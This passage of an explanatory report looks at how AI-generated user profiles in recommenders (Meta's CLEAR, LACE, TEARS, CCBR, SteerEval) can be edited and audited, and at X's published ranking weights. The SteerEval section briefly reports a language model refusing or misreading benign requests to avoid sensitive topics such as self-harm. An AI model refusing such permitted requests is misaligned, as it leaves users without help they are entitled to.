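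Their own test of profile edits gave quite different results from the original. They wrote a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies, then changed it to describe someone who prefers crime and mystery. The model predicted ratings for 330 films, 110 each from romance, action and crime. After the change, the predicted ratings rose by an average of 0.07 stars. They rose in all three genres, including romance, and the differences between genres were small enough to be chance. Crime films moved up the ranking by an average of about four places out of 330, which could also be chance.

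To find out why, the researchers divided the variation in predicted ratings into parts. When the model saw only titles, 48% of the variation depended on the item alone, 48% on the profile alone, and only 4% on the combination of the two, which is where personal taste has to appear. Adding item descriptions raised this last share to 16%.

In another test, they mixed one film a person had liked with 99 the person had never reviewed, and had the model rank all 100. Random guessing would put the liked film at the 50th percentile on average. UPR put it at the 54th with titles and at the 51st with descriptions. Ranking by popularity put it at the 70th, and a form of matrix factorisation trained to rank items put it at the 81st.

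The training data explain most of this. They contain only items that people chose and reviewed, so the model gets no examples of films that someone would have ignored. It can predict ratings well by learning which reviewers are generous and which films are good. The accuracy test has the same limitation, because it only reorders items that the person had already chosen. Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective rather than the idea of a written profile, and they recommend training the model to rank, with unchosen items among the examples.

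The two edit tests used different profiles and items, so the second does not strictly refute the first. But ranking a liked film barely above chance is weak evidence that people can control their recommendations by editing text. The reproduction's own experiments do not support its conclusion that editing helps users steer predictions towards reality.

### Proposing interests and checking them

Ana rarely rates or reviews anything, so her app must rely mainly on what she views. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for features including Instagram's Your Algorithm. It came out in October, after parts of the system had been in use for more than a year.

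CLEAR builds profiles in the background. It first selects a limited sample of a person's recent activity, favouring a spread of topics over the newest events, and groups related events together. Without this step, a weekend of watching football might crowd out the person's other interests. A language model then reads the sample and proposes interests in its own words, such as "fresh egg pasta", instead of choosing from a fixed list. The system also stores broader categories to organise these phrases.

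At this stage the phrases are only guesses, so the next step is grounding, which means checking each inferred interest against events in the person's own history. The system represents the phrase as a point in the same space as the items and searches the person's history for nearby events. It uses two matchers, one based on descriptions of the content and the other on which photos and videos people tend to engage with together. The events that either matcher finds form the interest's support set.

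The system drops an interest if its support set is too small. It also uses the support sets to find interests that are duplicates for a particular person. "Italian cooking" and "pasta recipes" mean different things, but if the same eleven clips support both for Ana, one of them is redundant. Someone who also watches clips about risotto might reasonably have both. The number, type and age of the supporting events help determine the order of the list. Separate checks remove labels that Meta's policies do not allow.

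CLEAR merges the surviving interests with the previous profile. An inferred interest can expire when the events behind it drop out of the history. The system stores a person's own additions and removals separately and gives them priority, so the next update cannot silently restore a tag that Ana deleted. In a comparison with 1,000 people in each group, updating the old profile gave slightly better results than writing a new one from the full history, with precision of 65.0% against 63.8% and recall of 11.4% against 11.0%. Meta estimates that updating needs 35% fewer AI chips than its previous arrangement.

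Finally, the app displays the highest-ranked interests. The others remain stored and can still affect recommendations, as "sports betting" might for Ana. Interests that users add need no supporting events, because someone taking up painting has no history of watching painting videos. Guo and colleagues also tested whether adding interests changes the feed, but a change would not show that the inferred interests were right.

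### How accurate the profiles are

Precision is the share of the listed interests that are correct. Recall is the share of the person's real interests that the list contains. A system that lists only "Italian cooking" for Ana might have perfect precision and very low recall. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

Guo and colleagues tested the language model that proposes interests against a list of each person's real interests. To make the lists, they showed people some proposed interests, and the people confirmed the right ones and added any that were missing. They compared Meta's specialised model, which has about 3 billion parameters, with Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and with Meta's previous generator. They tested each model with 232 to 250 people.

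| Generator | Precision, first ten | Recall, first ten | F1, first ten | F1, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised 3B model | 80.7% | 29.0% | 0.397 | 0.549 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.8% | 25.7% | 0.363 | 0.705 |
| Previous generator | 56.9% | 12.8% | 0.191 | 0.428 |

The recall figures look worse than they are, since ten tags can cover at most a third of the interests of someone who has thirty. Meta trained its small model to get the first ten tags right, and on those it slightly beats Gemini. Gemini is clearly better over the whole list, but in an earlier benchmark it cost about 216 times as much to run as a 3B model. The small model is the obvious choice for an app that shows only a short list, though an app that lets people open a long list gives up some quality by using it.

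The most direct test was a separate review in which 393 users rated 7,261 interests from their displayed profiles and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. That is a good result for a system that relies largely on viewing. But users rated only the interests the app displayed, so the result does not show how many were missing. An accurate interest can also be too broad to be useful, as "music" would be for most people.

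The reasons for the rejections are just as useful to a designer. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without personal interest, 29% reflected a passing interest, 21% reflected no interest at all, and about 9% were rejected for other reasons. In a profile of 100 tags, this would mean about five based on viewing without interest, three based on a passing interest, two that were wrong, and one rejected for another reason.

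Grounding can't do much about the most common of these mistakes. The sports betting clips that Ana's friend sent her are real events in her history, so an interest in sports betting would easily pass the check. Users would therefore need a delete button even if grounding worked perfectly.

### How much evidence to require

The designer also has to choose how many supporting events an interest needs. Guo and colleagues compared three settings. The last two columns of the table show their percentages applied to a hypothetical person with 45 real interests.

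| Events required | Precision | Recall | Correct tags | Wrong tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% | 21 | 9 |
| At least one | 74.5% | 41.5% | 19 | 6 |
| At least three | 77.4% | 28.7% | 13 | 4 |

With no minimum number of events, this person would see 30 tags, 9 of them wrong. Requiring one event removes 3 wrong tags and only 2 correct ones. Requiring three events removes another 2 or 3 wrong tags but also loses 6 correct ones. Meta chose three because it prioritizes the precision of the tags it displays.

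The stricter rule makes sense for a short list, because people may stop trusting a profile if every fourth or fifth tag looks absurd, and each wrong tag takes some effort to remove. But the rule is most likely to exclude interests that someone rarely has a chance to pursue. If Ana has seen only two videos about travelling with a wheelchair because the app has shown her no others, that interest will never reach her profile. A designer could instead keep interests with one or two events in the longer list, marked as less certain.

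A language model, not users, produced the reference list for this test, so these percentages are best used to compare settings. They can't be compared directly with the 88.5% from the user review.

The evidence is also imperfect. A language model rated 77.2% of the matches between events and interests as relevant. If the errors were independent, an interest with exactly three matched events would have about a 46% chance that all three were relevant. The matchers also linked only 54.4% of the events in people's histories to any interest in the profile.

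### Invented, vague, outdated and stereotyped interests

CLEAR shares several authors with *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), a public test of how well language models infer interests. The researchers gave eleven models histories of likes, viewing and skips, and asked for a list of interests with the events that supported each one. Another language model then discarded irrelevant events. An interest passed if it still had at least two deliberate signals such as likes, three passive ones such as long viewing, or one deliberate and two passive. It failed if it had too many skips or dislikes.

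On artificial histories assembled from real ones, every model had higher precision than recall. After grouping by category, 82.4% of DeepSeek-R1's predicted interests passed, but it found only 43.9% of the categories that at least one model had found and supported. The researchers conclude that missing interests are a bigger problem than invented ones.

That conclusion looks weaker for real people. When the researchers tested eight of the models on the histories of 593 users, DeepSeek-R1's precision fell to 57.3%, and the other models scored lower, down to 16.0%. Some of the interests that failed may be real, since a user who watched two clips about sourdough may be interested in it even if two clips are too few to pass. But the instructions specified exactly how much evidence an interest needed, and the models still listed interests that lacked it. Newer models may count better, but builders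 would still do better to use ordinary software for the counting, as CLEAR does, than to trust a language model to check its own claims.

A profile can also pass such a check by being vague, because almost any history supports "entertainment". Fostiropoulos and colleagues therefore gave a language model each interest with 50 items and asked it to pick up to five that had led to the interest. This is easy for "fresh egg pasta" but harder for "entertainment", which might fit most of the 50. On the artificial histories, the better models scored about 65% to 84%, and the two smallest scored about a third.

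However, a more specific label is not more likely to be true. A smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0% for specificity, almost the same as the original's 79.0%, but its precision was only 54.9%, compared with the original's 82.4%. The smaller model could write a label like "Neapolitan sourdough pizza" without good evidence, and someone who reads it in a profile may assume the evidence is good because the label is so specific.

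Outdated interests are harder to test for because researchers have to follow people over time, and GISTBench evaluates each history only once. The passing interests that CLEAR's users rejected show that the problem is real. Letting an interest expire when its evidence disappears helps, but it may remove skiing from someone's profile every summer. An app could ask the user before deleting an interest that once had strong support. If the user confirms it, it becomes a declared interest that no longer depends on recent viewing.

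How far back a system should look may also depend on the medium. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) studied 64 employees of the music service Deezer. Three language models each wrote profiles of every participant's listening over the past 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, using 15 of the person's most played tracks from each period. The participants rated their own 12 profiles and 5 that belonged to other people, without knowing which were which. They rated their own higher, and the length of the period made no significant difference, but it did matter which language model had written the profile.

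Ratings also varied with people's taste. Listeners with narrow tastes tended to rate their profiles higher, probably because 15 tracks represent them better. Profiles with more rap received lower ratings and profiles with more metal higher ones, even after the researchers adjusted for the listeners' usual genres, their age and how specialised their tastes were. The language models may have learned poorer or more stereotyped descriptions of rap, but a study of 64 employees of one company is too small to establish the cause. A builder should still check accuracy separately for different groups, because a good average can hide bad profiles for some of them.

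Stereotypes are a greater risk when a model guesses who someone is as well as what they like. *EchoTrace* (2026) compared a language model's guesses about film viewers' attributes, such as gender, age and occupation, with the recorded ones. The guesses were heavily concentrated on a few values and overstated the size of dominant gender groups. An app that only recommends films can list "romantic comedies" in a profile and has little reason to add that the viewer is probably a young woman.

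### Profiles that read well and recommend badly

Sguerra and colleagues also used the written profiles to recommend music, to test whether profiles that people recognise as their own produce good recommendations. Arustashvili and Balog (2025), in *SciNUP*, describe the result as only a weak correlation between how representative a profile seemed and how good the resulting recommendations were.

A profile can please the person it describes without leading to good recommendations. "You enjoy melancholy indie rock from the 2000s" may delight that person and still fit thousands of songs, most of which they would skip. A dull list of twelve artists would probably produce better recommendations. Profiles and recommendations therefore need separate tests, because asking people only whether their profiles sound right may not improve the recommendations, and looking only at the recommendations may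 lead to profiles that nobody recognises.

For each of 1,000 researchers, Arustashvili and Balog had a language model summarise the earlier half of their publications. They then tested how well three recommendation methods, ranging from keyword search to ranking by a language model, could use the summary to find, among 1,000 candidates, the papers that the researcher went on to cite. Language models classed 679 of the summaries as narrow, 256 as medium and 65 as broad. The broad summaries gave worse recommendations with all three methods.

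A broad profile can still be specific. One published example covers X-rays from black holes, cosmic rays in molecular clouds and quantum Hall effects. Such profiles are probably hard to search with because, as the researchers suggest, a search using the whole text looks for papers that match every interest at once, and few papers do. CLEAR avoids this by searching for each interest separately, which is a good reason to store a profile as a list even if the app displays it as a paragraph.

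Nobody checked the SciNUP summaries with the researchers they describe, and some look doubtful. One describes a researcher who works on both the mathematics of a particular operator and a neutrino experiment in Japan, with expertise in the interplay between mathematical theory and experimental analysis. Such a person may exist, but the dataset identifies authors by name, so the profile may combine two people with the same name, and the language model may have made up the connection between them. The same could happen to Ana if her brother watches football on her account. A list would show "Italian cooking" and "football tactics" as separate tags, and she could delete the one that isn't hers. A well-written paragraph might describe her as someone who loves the passion and tradition of Italian life, and she might not notice the mistake.

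## Making a correction change the recommendations

Ana deletes "football tactics" from her profile, since it came from her brother's viewing, and adds "watercolour painting", which she has just taken up. The app saves both edits, and her profile now describes her correctly, but the next day her feed contains two football clips and no painting. This can happen without a bug, because the profile is only one influence on the feed and an edit can lose its effect at any stage between the profile and the screen.

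### Where an edit gets lost

An added interest can fail to change the recommendations as early as the retrieval stage. If the app looks only for videos near Ana's embedding and posts from accounts she follows, it may find nothing about watercolours. The ranking stage can only order the candidates it receives, so it can't add painting content, however strongly it favours it. The app therefore has to search for the new topic directly.

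If it does find some painting videos, they may still lose in ranking. The score depends largely on what the app expects Ana to do, and she has never watched or liked a video of this kind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a term to the score that does not depend on past behaviour:

score = predicted engagement + w × match with the user's request

Suppose a pasta clip has a predicted engagement of 0.60 and a match of 0 with Ana's request, while a painting clip has a predicted engagement of 0.20 and a match of 0.9. The painting clip scores 0.38 when w = 0.2, below the pasta clip's 0.60, but rises above it to 0.65 when w = 0.5. In their tests, the researchers got better results by combining each film's rank on the two measures than by adding the raw scores.

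A language model can judge how well an item matches a request, but it cannot judge millions of items for every new request. Carroll and colleagues had a language model produce 220,000 such judgements and trained embedding models to imitate them. The app can compute the item embeddings in advance, so it only has to embed each new request. This takes little enough computation that the app can search the whole catalogue, which lets the request affect retrieval as well as ranking.

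Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the method. Each person spent eight minutes with genre and decade filters alone and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control higher with requests (5.4, compared with 4.4 without) and their satisfaction higher too (5.7, compared with 4.9). They marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without. That difference could be chance, but the study is too small to show that requests leave engagement unchanged.

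When Ana deletes the interest "football tactics", the app may stop deliberately searching for football, but her embedding still reflects the matches her brother watched, so ordinary retrieval will keep finding more football. The app has to check every candidate against her deletions, however it was retrieved.

Later behaviour can also undo an edit. Meta's CLEAR stores edits separately so that an update cannot restore a deleted tag, but this protects only the profile. The ranking model also learns from viewing, so one more match watched by her brother could bring football back to the feed while the tag stays deleted. The app has to apply the stored edit every time it builds a feed.

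### Computing recommendations from the profile itself

One way to make edits to a profile change the recommendations is to compute the recommendations from the profile. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) does this for scientific papers and talks with a system called LACE. LACE starts with a large list of readable concepts, such as "sentiment analysis", and computes embeddings for these and for every sentence in the titles and abstracts of the papers a person has saved. The concepts closest to those sentences become the profile. LACE then divides the sentences among these concepts and averages the embeddings of each concept's sentences. It scores a new paper by comparing the paper's sentences with the averages nearest to it.

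If a researcher switches off "sentiment analysis", LACE leaves out the average for that concept, and if she renames it, LACE divides up the sentences again. A simulation tested the effect using concept recall, the study's measure of a concept's presence in the top 20 recommendations. Switching off a concept reduced its recall from 36.7% to 25.9% but didn't eliminate it, while selecting only that concept raised recall to 49.8%.

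The words in the profile affect the ranking less than they seem to. When the researchers ranked papers by the concept names alone, without the averages, NDCG@20 on papers that were new to the system fell from 0.294 to 0.127. The ranking therefore depends heavily on numbers the user can't read, although she can read the label on each interest. The averages also limit what she can add, because they are built only from sentences in papers she already has. If Ana's app worked this way, it might represent "watercolour painting" by whatever she had watched about decorating cakes. Mysore and colleagues regard adding a completely new interest as closer to search than to recommendation.

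Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, start from a written summary of about 170 words. One network turns the summary into an embedding, and another does the same for the person's ratings. The system then blends them:

blend = α × summary embedding + (1 − α) × ratings embedding

The recommendations depend only on the text when α is 1, and editing the text has no effect when α is 0. Training pulls the two embeddings towards each other so that a single network can turn either one, or any blend, into recommendations. To simulate a drastic edit, the researchers had GPT-4 swap each person's favourite and least favourite genres in the summary. The recommendations changed more as α rose, but accuracy was highest when α was between 0 and 1. A user who can see the summary but not α can't know how much an edit will change the recommendations.

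Many clothes, songs and videos have no useful text to summarise. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents CCBR, a system in which AI models describe product photographs, film trailers or music. A language model combines the descriptions of a person's items into a profile, and an encoder turns the profile into an embedding that fits an existing recommender. CCBR gives none of the models titles or artists' names, so the profile cannot include what a language model learned about a famous film in training. Writing a profile takes 10 to 13 seconds on one graphics processor. Turning it into an embedding takes about 20 milliseconds, so recommendations can change almost immediately after an edit.

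The table compares these systems with recommenders that use embeddings of people's histories. All figures are NDCG, measured on the first 20 recommendations for LACE and TEARS and the first 100 for CCBR, so they are comparable only within a row.

| System and data | History embedding | Readable profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, saved papers | 0.168 | 0.089 | 0.249 |
| TEARS, Netflix films | 0.540 | 0.509 | 0.544 |
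| CCBR, films | 0.503 | 0.480 | – |
| CCBR, clothes | 0.270 | 0.222 | – |
| CCBR, songs | 0.462 | 0.323 | – |

CCBR loses about 5% of its accuracy on films, 18% on clothes and 30% on songs when it relies on the profile. Öncel and colleagues call the loss modest, which is fair for films but hard to accept for songs. LACE outperformed its competitors on papers that nobody had saved in the training data, because a history embedding contains no information about an item without a history.

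Combining the two kinds of information gives the best accuracy in the table, but it brings back the hidden channel. The combined version of LACE only reorders the 100 papers that the embedding method ranked highest, so papers on a new interest can be missed at retrieval, as they were for Ana. In TEARS, the old ratings still influence the recommendations, which weakens the effect of the new text. The accuracy gain is also uncertain. When Öncel and colleagues ran TEARS with α fixed at 0.5, it did worse on all three of their datasets than the recommenders it was built on. Penaloza and colleagues had tuned α for each dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

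Of these three systems, only LACE has a published test with people editing their own profiles. Twenty computer science researchers each used LACE for about 20 to 25 minutes and a simpler system for as long. The simpler system only let them exclude papers from the set used to represent them. After tuning, NDCG@5 rose from 0.509 to 0.748 with LACE and from 0.483 to 0.675 with the simpler system. LACE's recommendations clearly improved, but its advantage over the simpler system could be due to chance. The people running the study had also filled out each starting set semi-automatically so that it would contain some unwanted papers, which left more to correct than a good profile might.

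While correcting their profiles, the participants deleted about five concepts each and added about one. Afterwards, they switched concepts on or off about seven times and added less than one on average. People evidently find it easier to react to a list than to write one, so a profile editor should make deleting and switching off its quickest actions.

### Which edits work and which fail

Asking a recommender for more of something is easier than asking for less. *SteerEval* tested both kinds of request on films. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote a profile of each person and used it, with a short description of each film, to predict that person's ratings. The researchers then added a sentence to the profile, such as "The user does not want to see Mystery movies", and ranked the films again.

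The test covered 94 topics, with ten users each: 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as the death of a dog. Each ranking contained 50 films with the topic and 50 without, and the score was the chance that a randomly chosen film with the topic ranked above one without it. A random order scores 0.5. Requests for more of a topic raised the average score for 89 topics, and requests for less lowered it for 76. The typical change was small, a rise of 0.048 for "more" and a fall of 0.027 for "less".

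Requests for less of a genre lowered scores about four times as much as requests for less of a content-warning topic. Asking to avoid films in which a dog dies lowered the score by only 0.001, too little to help the person who asked. When the researchers added a note to each film's description on whether the topic applied, the average drop for content warnings grew from 0.017 to 0.172. The main problem was that the model lacked information about what happened in the films. A larger, newer model would probably have more of this information, but a person who needs to avoid a subject should get a filter based on reliable information about each item.

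Some systems recommend more of a topic when a user asks for less of it. *SteerEval* also tried ranking films by how close their embeddings were to the profile's embedding, which is much faster than asking a language model to rate each one. With this method, unwanted films rose by 0.047 after requests for less of them. The sentence "does not want war films" is about war films, so adding it to the profile moves the profile's embedding towards them. Penaloza and colleagues found the same problem with short instructions and addressed it by subtracting the unwanted topic's embedding instead of adding it.

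CCBR had a related weakness. Öncel and colleagues edited profiles, for example by changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror". A version trained only on likes did not consistently recommend less of the genre, but it did after training on profiles that included dislikes. Deleting every mention of a genre worked without this extra training. When a user rejects a topic, an app like this should therefore remove the topic from the profile text and keep the rejection in a separate list, unless its builders have checked that the model responds correctly to dislikes.

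The effect of an edit also depends on its wording and on how much of the profile it changes. *SteerEval* found that stricter wording had a stronger effect, and that having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence at the end. An added sentence may contradict something earlier in the profile, and a rewrite can remove such contradictions. But the language model refused or misread many requests about sensitive topics, so the researchers excluded 53 content warnings. A user who asks to avoid scenes of self-harm should not receive a refusal, so developers need to test such requests before releasing an app.

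### Joining the profile to an existing recommender

A company with a large working recommender is unlikely to replace it with a written user profile. Guo and colleagues describe how Meta kept its rankers and connected CLEAR's profile to them.

When someone adds "watercolour painting" on Instagram, CLEAR looks for videos in four ways. It searches for the phrase and for rewordings suited to that person's profile, looks for items near any related events in their history, finds items whose embeddings are near the phrase's, and uses a generative model to propose more. It discards off-topic candidates and adds the rest to the ordinary pool. It then temporarily adds terms to the ranking score that favour the painting videos, and can reserve a few top positions for them.

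Without some limit, this could flood the feed with watercolours. CLEAR counts how many matching videos the person has recently seen, including those the ordinary recommender found, and weakens the boost as the count rises. The count fades with time, and the system then looks for new videos again. In a six-day trial, a faster and better calibrated version of this control reduced Meta's measure of flooding by 15.4%. The person's reactions also feed into the recommender's normal training, so it may learn to suggest painting without the boost.

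Guo and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the whole feed with and without CLEAR, so any loss of accuracy cannot be compared with the losses in the table above. They report that users liked 11.6% of the videos matched to a declared interest and 9.9% of their other recommendations, but the users also skipped the matched videos slightly more often and spent less time on them.

CLEAR usually responds quickly when a person adds an interest. Among people who went on to view more than ten videos, an average of 79.6% of each person's newly declared interests led to at least one matching video later the same day. One matching video is a lenient standard, but declared interests also accounted for at least 5% of recommendations for 82.6% of eligible users who had declared one. A separate AI model that analyzed the videos classified 87.2% of the matches as on topic.

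These figures do not show how much of the response CLEAR caused, since some people would have seen a matching video anyway. Meta therefore randomly assigned users to five groups. One had the complete system, and the others had successively more of it switched off. The table lists the layers in the order they were removed and shows how much each removal further reduced the share of new interests that received a match the same day.

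| Layer removed | Further loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts | 8.7 |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 |
| Filters for unwanted topics | None measurable |
| Dedicated search for candidates | 13.7 |
| All layers | 33.5 |

The total is strong evidence that the edits themselves changed the feed. The individual losses are harder to interpret, because they depend on the order of removal. For example, there might be 30 new interests for which only the dedicated search finds any videos. Videos for 10 of them rank high enough to appear without help, and videos for the other 20 need either the boosts or the reserved positions. Switching off the boosts first loses nothing, because the reserved positions still make those videos appear. Switching off the reserved positions next loses 20 interests, and ending the search loses the last 10. But ending the search first loses all 30 at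 once, which is the same total, and the other layers then seem to contribute nothing.

So the 13.7 points measure what the search adds after Meta has removed the boosts and reserved positions. That does not make the search the most important layer in every sense, and it might well have looked more important if Meta had removed it first. When the researchers counted only matches within the first 16 videos, the three layers contributed 12 to 13 points each, so a builder should expect to need all of them.

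Removing a topic from recommendations proved harder than adding one. CLEAR's standard filter removes items in the same group as the suppressed interest, but a similar video in another group can get through. In a separate randomised trial, Meta kept this filter and also lowered the rank of ordinary recommendations that resembled the suppressed interest. Compared with the filter alone, this reduced the reappearance of suppressed interests by 11.8% on the same day, 21.8% after 7 days, 15.3% after 14 and 24.0% after 28.

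The improvement lasted for four weeks, and few studies of such controls have tested whether their effects last that long. But a 24% reduction still leaves 76% of the reappearances that occurred with the filter alone. Guo and colleagues do not give the underlying rate. If 40 of every 100 suppressed interests came back with the filter alone, about 30 would still come back with the better system, and the users who had suppressed them might reasonably conclude that the button was broken.

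### What audits of the buttons have found

People had reached that conclusion about YouTube years earlier. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined YouTube's controls using data from 22,722 volunteers. The data covered more than 560 million recommended videos, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation Shows That YouTube’s User Controls are Ineffective*.

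YouTube's controls included "Not interested", "Dislike", a button to stop recommendations from a channel, and the option to remove a video from the watch history. The Verge's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ and ‘not interested’ buttons barely work, study finds* reported that even the most effective control let through more than half of the recommendations similar to what a user had rejected. The weakest made almost no difference. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) notes that stopping recommendations from a channel worked best, probably because it specifies exactly what to block.

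The Mozilla study has the strength of measuring real people's feeds, but those people kept watching whatever they liked, so their viewing could also have brought an unwanted topic back. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling everything their cloned TikTok accounts did. In their experiment, cooking and fitness returned after being rejected more often than sports betting did. The experiment does not show whether TikTok handles gambling differently or has fewer gambling videos to offer.

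Audit results can become outdated within a few years. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found significant changes. It also examined the data that TikTok held on the study's automated accounts and found signs that, in some set-ups, the recommender might have ignored explicit actions such as likes. An auditor could therefore conclude that a button doesn't work when the platform never counted the click.

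### When people say one thing and do another

Suppose Ana removes football from her profile and then watches an entire football clip. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just been passing the time. If the system always prioritises what she watches, the delete button is nearly useless. But if it always prioritises her edits, it may keep filtering out football because of a request she has forgotten.

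Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, argues that deliberate requests should usually override viewing history. Asking to stop seeing a topic is far less ambiguous than watching a video about it. He imagines someone who watches videos about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing videos about the illness because the system recorded what the person watched but not why.

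The argument for relying on behaviour is that people often predict their own choices badly. Someone may ask for long documentaries and then skip every one, and a service that kept sending them would serve that person poorly. This is a good reason to let an unused request fade, but a weaker reason to cancel a removal, because wrongly cancelling a removal can do more harm than wrongly keeping it. If the app wrongly keeps football out, Ana misses some clips that she could still search for. Restoring betting videos just after someone who is trying to stop gambling has given in and watched one may do real harm.

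Trattner would make how a correction works depend on the type of request. An explicit removal or pause should last for its stated time unless the user changes it, and reading one related article should not end it. "Show less" can remain adaptive if the app explains what the request means. His article focuses on reducing topics, and the table extends his rules to adding them.

| Request | What later viewing may change | When the request ends |
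|---|---|---|
| Remove this topic | Nothing | When the user restores it |
| Pause it for a month | Nothing | After a month |
| Show less of it | How much less | When the user changes it, or gradually with notice |
| Add this topic | How often it appears | When the user removes it, or after the app has asked |

Strict removals can take out too much if the app misunderstands a topic. Trattner therefore wants the app to show how it interpreted a request and let the user correct that interpretation. It should also show what will replace a removed topic, and keep accounts the user deliberately follows. A reader might want fewer disaster videos but still want everything from a local newspaper, including its report on a flood.

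Trattner points to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which recommend that young people's feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, though they inform assessments of whether platforms meet their duties under the Digital Services Act. There is little reason not to give adults' feedback the same effects.

### A test for any profile editor

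A reviewer can test whether profile edits change a company's recommendations without having access to its code. The following test combines the cloned accounts used by Kaplan and colleagues with the longer follow-up from Meta's suppression trial.

1. Prepare at least five pairs of test accounts for each topic, and give both accounts in a pair the same viewing history. Include a common topic such as cooking, a narrow one such as watercolour painting, and something a person might urgently want to avoid.
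2. Record the first 200 recommendations in each account. Have someone who does not know which account is which mark the items that belong to the topic.
3. Edit the profile of one account in each pair, chosen at random, and leave the other alone. Test additions, removals and requests for less separately. Check the settings or a copy of the account's data to confirm that the platform recorded the edit.
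4. Make both accounts behave identically, for example by watching every item for two seconds. Record another 200 recommendations on the same day, and again after 7 and 28 days.
5. Then let both accounts in some pairs watch several items on the topic to the end, and see whether the edit survives.

The comparison with the unedited accounts matters because feeds change even without edits. Suppose football falls from 12% to 5% of the feed in the edited accounts, and from 12% to 10% in the unedited ones. Then 5 of the 7 percentage points are due to the edit. The reviewer should also check the topics nobody edited, since an app could reduce football by making the whole feed less personal.

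The way a correction fails suggests the cause. If an added topic never appears, however far the reviewer scrolls, the app probably retrieves no candidates for it. If the topic appears only far down, the app is retrieving candidates but ranking them too low. If an edit works on the first day but has faded by day 28, a temporary boost has probably run out or later inferences have overwritten the edit. A reviewer inside the company can confirm the cause by tracing one matching video through the logs.

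The standard for passing depends on the button's label. A "Remove" button should cut recommendations on the topic to nearly zero and keep them there, even after someone uses the account to watch a related clip. A "Show less" button needs only to produce a clear and lasting drop compared with the unedited accounts. If the app cannot keep a topic out, it should relabel the "Remove" button until it can.

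## Turning a weighted ranking score into a reason

Even if Ana can correct her profile, she may want to know why a particular post is near the top of her feed. Many feeds rank posts by a score that is a weighted sum, so software can split the score into parts and check which ones mattered. X is the best case to study because it has published its weights. It has released much of its ranking system, but a reader still can't use the releases to explain a single post's rank.

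### How the score works

X turns its predictions of what a user will do with a post into a score by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

For each person and post, a neural network estimates the probabilities, such as how likely Ana is to reply. People at X choose the weights, which are largely the same for everybody and set how much a reply counts compared with a like.

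JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X published in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions, including whether Ana will like, reply to or repost a post, copy its link or follow its author, and how many seconds she will spend on it. Muting, blocking, reporting and tapping "Not interested" have negative weights, so a post loses points if the model predicts that Ana might do any of these.

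X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so anyone explaining a ranking can compare the terms in two posts' scores directly.

### What X has published

The company, then still called Twitter, first released parts of its code on 31 March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, discusses the formula in that release, the first of its kind from a major platform. Narayanan was pleased that the formula gave negative feedback a large weight, because people could then improve their feeds by spending some time rejecting what they didn't want. But he warned that platforms change their weights often, and Twitter had already updated the file once.

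Other readers were less satisfied. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, found no sign that the published parts were fake but called the release highly redacted, since it lacked important parameters, the trained models and the data. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’*, reported that critics thought releasing code without the data needed to understand it was close to misinformation.

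X replaced that system and published code for the new one on 20 January 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, had promised a new release every four weeks with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The January code described the score as a weighted combination of predictions but left out the weights. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that they remained in hidden configuration files. The next large release came on 15 May, when the repository's history still contained only three entries. According to X's notes, the release added a version of the retrieval and ranking process that outsiders could run from start to finish.

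X released the working weights on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the release included the parameters for weighting different signals and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger. Antipov (2026) also describes the new file of working weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (in Russian, "Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like").

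The weights soon changed. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* logs each release of the code, and its entry from around the start of December lists several new values. The table compares some of them with the August weights and with the 2023 weights, which *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and the software vendor PostEverywhere reproduce. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Late 2026 |
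|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | – | – |
| Reply to a mutual follower's original post | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copy the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Tap "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between the weights in this table matter, because doubling every weight would leave the order of the posts unchanged. A change in one weight therefore doesn't by itself show a change in X's priorities. Mick notes that the penalty for "Not interested" has grown, which is true relative to the weight on copying a link. But relative to the weight on likes it has fallen, from 86.4 times the like weight in August to 78.7 times now. Comparisons with 2023 are even less reliable, because a different model now makes the predictions. If the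 new model predicts more replies than the old one did, a smaller weight on replies could have the same effect.

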